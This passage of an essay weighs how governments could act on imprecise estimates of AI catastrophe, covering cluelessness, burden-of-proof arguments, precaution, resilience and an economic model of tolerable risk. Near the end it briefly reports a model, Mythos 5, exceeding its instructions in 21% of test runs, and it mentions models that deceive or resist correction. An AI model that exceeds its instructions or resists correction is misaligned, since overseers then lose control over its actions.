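Accepting both bets has a higher expected value than refusing both under every probability in the credal set, so even the maximality rule excludes refusing both if the person applies it to whole plans rather than to each bet separately. Elga can answer that nothing holds Sally to the plan once the first bet is over. This is a difficulty for Sally but a smaller one for a government, which can put both measures in the same bill. The bets are a good reason to decide on related measures together, but they seem a weaker reason to believe that everyone must have an exact probability of catastrophe.

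### When no threshold lies outside the range

A range from 0% to 100% contains every threshold, so the maximality rule recommends no measure that has a cost. A narrower range can also fail to settle a decision if people don't know whether a measure would help or do harm. Suppose some members of a credal set imply that a pause in AI development would lower the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, while others imply that it would raise the probability by two points because less careful developers would catch up. The pause would then be better under some members and worse under others, even if it cost nothing.

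Mogensen describes this predicament for charitable giving. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Indirect effects complicate what would otherwise be an easy choice. Saving lives may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may be good or bad. Privately funded bed nets may also affect how local governments run their health services. These effects could continue for centuries and outweigh the lives saved today.

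Mogensen argues that if our evidence about such effects supports only a wide set of probabilities, and we follow the maximality rule, then someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer either charity to the other. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness.

The usual reply is to estimate all the effects as well as possible and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Hilary Greaves, who started the recent debate, calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis prefers to call our credences about such effects fragile, meaning further thought could easily change them. On that view, a donor can still act on a best guess but has more reason to investigate first.

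*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that Mogensen's paper understates our uncertainty by leaving out considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Anthony DiGiovanni wrote about this problem, called unawareness, in 2025. A credal set can contain many probabilities for a listed outcome, but it has no obvious place for an outcome that isn't on the list. A 2026 forum post that supports Elga and borrows his title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects an argument that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no reason to prefer any action over another. That argument needs imprecise credences, so someone convinced by the two bets can reject it.

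Adopting a precise credence is a quick way to avoid cluelessness, because it always yields a recommendation. But if the evidence leaves open whether a pause in AI development would help, the recommendation may depend on a number that could just as easily have been set a little higher or lower. Cluelessness is less of a problem for some AI policies than for others. People can disagree about whether a pause would reduce the danger, but it is harder to see how testing a model for dangerous behaviour and publishing the results would increase it by much.

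### Whether governments should use the estimates

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Their concern is legitimacy. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom must justify doing so without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials restrict the open release of AI models, for example, they have to explain to the people who would have benefited why a speculative danger outweighs their loss. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to the estimates as research, or to companies using them privately.

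Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction from past cases. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to support such an estimate.

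The second is deductive, from a model of how something works. This works for asteroids when combined with observation. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. People have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how much computation the brain performs, but the assumptions behind these predictions are far less reliable, and the predictions don't address whether anyone would lose control of the AI.

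The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that relying on judgement only spares the forecaster from explaining the inductive or deductive grounds for an estimate, and doesn't remove the need for them. They also doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show who exaggerates small probabilities. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. That figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the random variation in the difference between their scores cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts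 would be enough, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with probabilities below 1%. So the exaggeration is detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about unlikely AI disasters.

The most practical worry is that a 1% chance of billions of deaths implies so many expected deaths that it seems to justify drastic measures, including stopping AI development, even though nobody can show that the 1% shouldn't be 0.01%. When officials don't multiply the probability by the number of deaths, it may have little effect on their decisions. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

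This argument is strong against a ban, which requires a fairly high probability to justify it, but much weaker against measures with low thresholds, which don't require anyone to choose between 1% and 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an estimate when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim compares the probability of catastrophe under two policies, and they have no past cases or reliable model for it either.

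### High stakes and the burden of proof

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) takes nearly the opposite view from Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay on who bears the burden of proof. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they treat many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients and accept many false alarms. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because they consider a false conviction the worse mistake.

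Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing seven people. The night before the launch was freezing. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals called O-rings could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two of its 135 flights, much closer to the engineers' figure.

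Nobody had run large trials on the shuttle, so the engineers' figure was partly a judgement. Price says risk managers often have to work with probabilities that are imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative assessments. They can't avoid using such probabilities when they have to choose, because doing nothing is one of the options.

This is a good reply to the demand that only well-founded probabilities should influence policy. But the engineers had better grounds than AI experts do. They had designed the booster, and they could name the part that would fail and the temperature that would cause it. Delaying the launch would also have done little harm. A government would need a stronger case to delay AI development for years than NASA needed to postpone a launch until the weather warmed.

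Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 38,000 times higher. Almost every published estimate exceeds the aviation bound, so Price is right that the danger deserves serious attention. But for the same reason, the bound doesn't help a government choose between research, licensing and a ban.

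The principle can apply to both sides of a decision. If a ban might leave the most dangerous systems to secret military projects, the ban could also lead to disaster, and a low bar for taking disasters seriously doesn't favour either policy. A related worry is that people could use tiny probabilities of enormous harm to forbid almost anything. Price answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this answer relies on the estimates they reject.

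Their dispute is therefore partly about fairness. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would disregard the danger, because they may be risking everyone's life, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict what people may build. A more precise p(doom) would not settle which burden should be heavier.

### Precaution for one decision or for many

The precautionary principle seems to let governments act without precise probabilities. Very roughly, it requires them to avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that whether it rules out a policy depends on how many decisions they judge at once.

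Suppose a regulator blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies want to release 100 models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing one. Each release passes on its own. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the regulator would have to block the same releases if it judged them as a group. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take this longer view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

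Comparing expected benefits and losses largely avoids this problem. If each release brings a benefit B and a 0.1% chance of a loss L, then 100 releases bring 100 × B and an expected loss of just under 0.1 × L, so the comparison comes out almost the same for one release as for all of them. The problem comes from using a fixed cut-off for the probability and ignoring the size of the benefit. But the comparison requires an estimate of that 0.1%, and a precautionary regulator hoped to decide without one.

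Vredenburgh also discusses dangers that build up as AI spreads through connected institutions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had been reducing their cash reserves for decades without trouble, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. No early failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules. After the crisis, central banks began to rely on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A government could learn something useful about its exposure from similar tests of power grids or hospitals that depend on AI, whatever its estimate of p(doom).

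### Measures that pay at any probability

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. The ordinary benefits of these policies cover their cost, so the threshold C/L is zero or less, and the policies are justified under every probability in any credal set.

They developed the idea over the next two years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected and write that it "must become central".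 In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a similar case for critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think organisations are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

A hospital that can still treat patients when its AI systems fail copes better with a software fault, a cyberattack or a rogue agent, so sceptics and pessimists can both support paying for this resilience. But resilience removes a large share of the risk from accidents and probably a much smaller share of the risk from a system that can plan around people's defences, so pessimists would want to go further. A government that adopts only the measures everyone agrees on is in practice acting on the lowest estimate in the range.

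In an essay, Cosmos Institute proposes replacing p(doom) with falsifiable claims about mechanisms. Researchers can predict that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models above some level of capability will resist correction, and then test those predictions. The essay also lists ways institutions already spend money without knowing the odds. They fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures they can reverse, set limits on observable harms, and demand results before committing more. Governments, for example, pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability for the next pandemic.

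A regulator could follow this advice by forbidding companies to deploy any agent that exceeds its instructions in more than 5% of test runs. Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 21% of runs in the UK institute's tests, so it would have failed. Anyone can repeat such a test, which makes the rule much easier to justify to the public than one based on a person's p(doom).

But the regulator still has to justify a limit of 5% rather than 1% or 20%, which depends on how likely such misbehaviour is to lead to serious harm. Budgets also imply probabilities. If a government funds a measure that is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and rejects an equally affordable one that is worthwhile only if it is above 5%, it is acting as if the probability is between 1% and 5%. Officials may have good reasons not to publish that range, but they could still work it out and ask whether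 they believe it.

### How much risk an economic model would tolerate

Economists can also ask how high p(doom) would have to be to change a decision. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to build AI that does all human work. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without the AI. If the planner builds it, everyone dies at once with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows much faster. If W₀ is the total value of the future without the AI and W₁ is its value when the AI is safe, the planner is indifferent when W₀ = (1 − p) × W₁. The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

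They calculate this for growth rates from 5% to 40%, several discount rates, and four levels of risk aversion. In their model, risk aversion determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. The table uses growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. The last column repeats the calculation with a different assumption about people's current wealth.

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of extinction | If people now consume 50 times subsistence |
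|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a relative risk aversion coefficient of 1.5 realistic and conclude that the planner should build such AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. When the coefficient is 1 or below, the value of extra consumption has no upper limit, so enormous wealth can compensate for a large risk of death. Above 1, that value approaches a ceiling, so people already close to it have little to gain from taking the risk.

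How close they are depends on how much the model assumes people consume today. It measures consumption in multiples of the level people need to survive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. At 50 times, which seems more plausible, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to 8.8%. Hubinger's 10% would still be too high, but Carlsmith's original 5% would be acceptable. The threshold is as sensitive to assumptions about human welfare as p(doom) is to assumptions about AI, so even a perfectly precise probability would not be enough for the planner to decide whether to build.

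The model's results on spending are steadier. Suppose nobody can stop the AI, and the planner can only pay to make it safer. With a risk aversion of 1 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth people would be back to today's standard of living within about seven years. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up 25%.

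Even if safety research lowered the probability of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same formula would justify spending about 2% of consumption on it every year, or 1.4% if people now consume 50 times subsistence. Growiec and Prettner put current spending on AI safety at close to 0%. On these assumptions, someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% should both want to spend far more, provided they agree that the money would reduce the risk by that tenth of a point.
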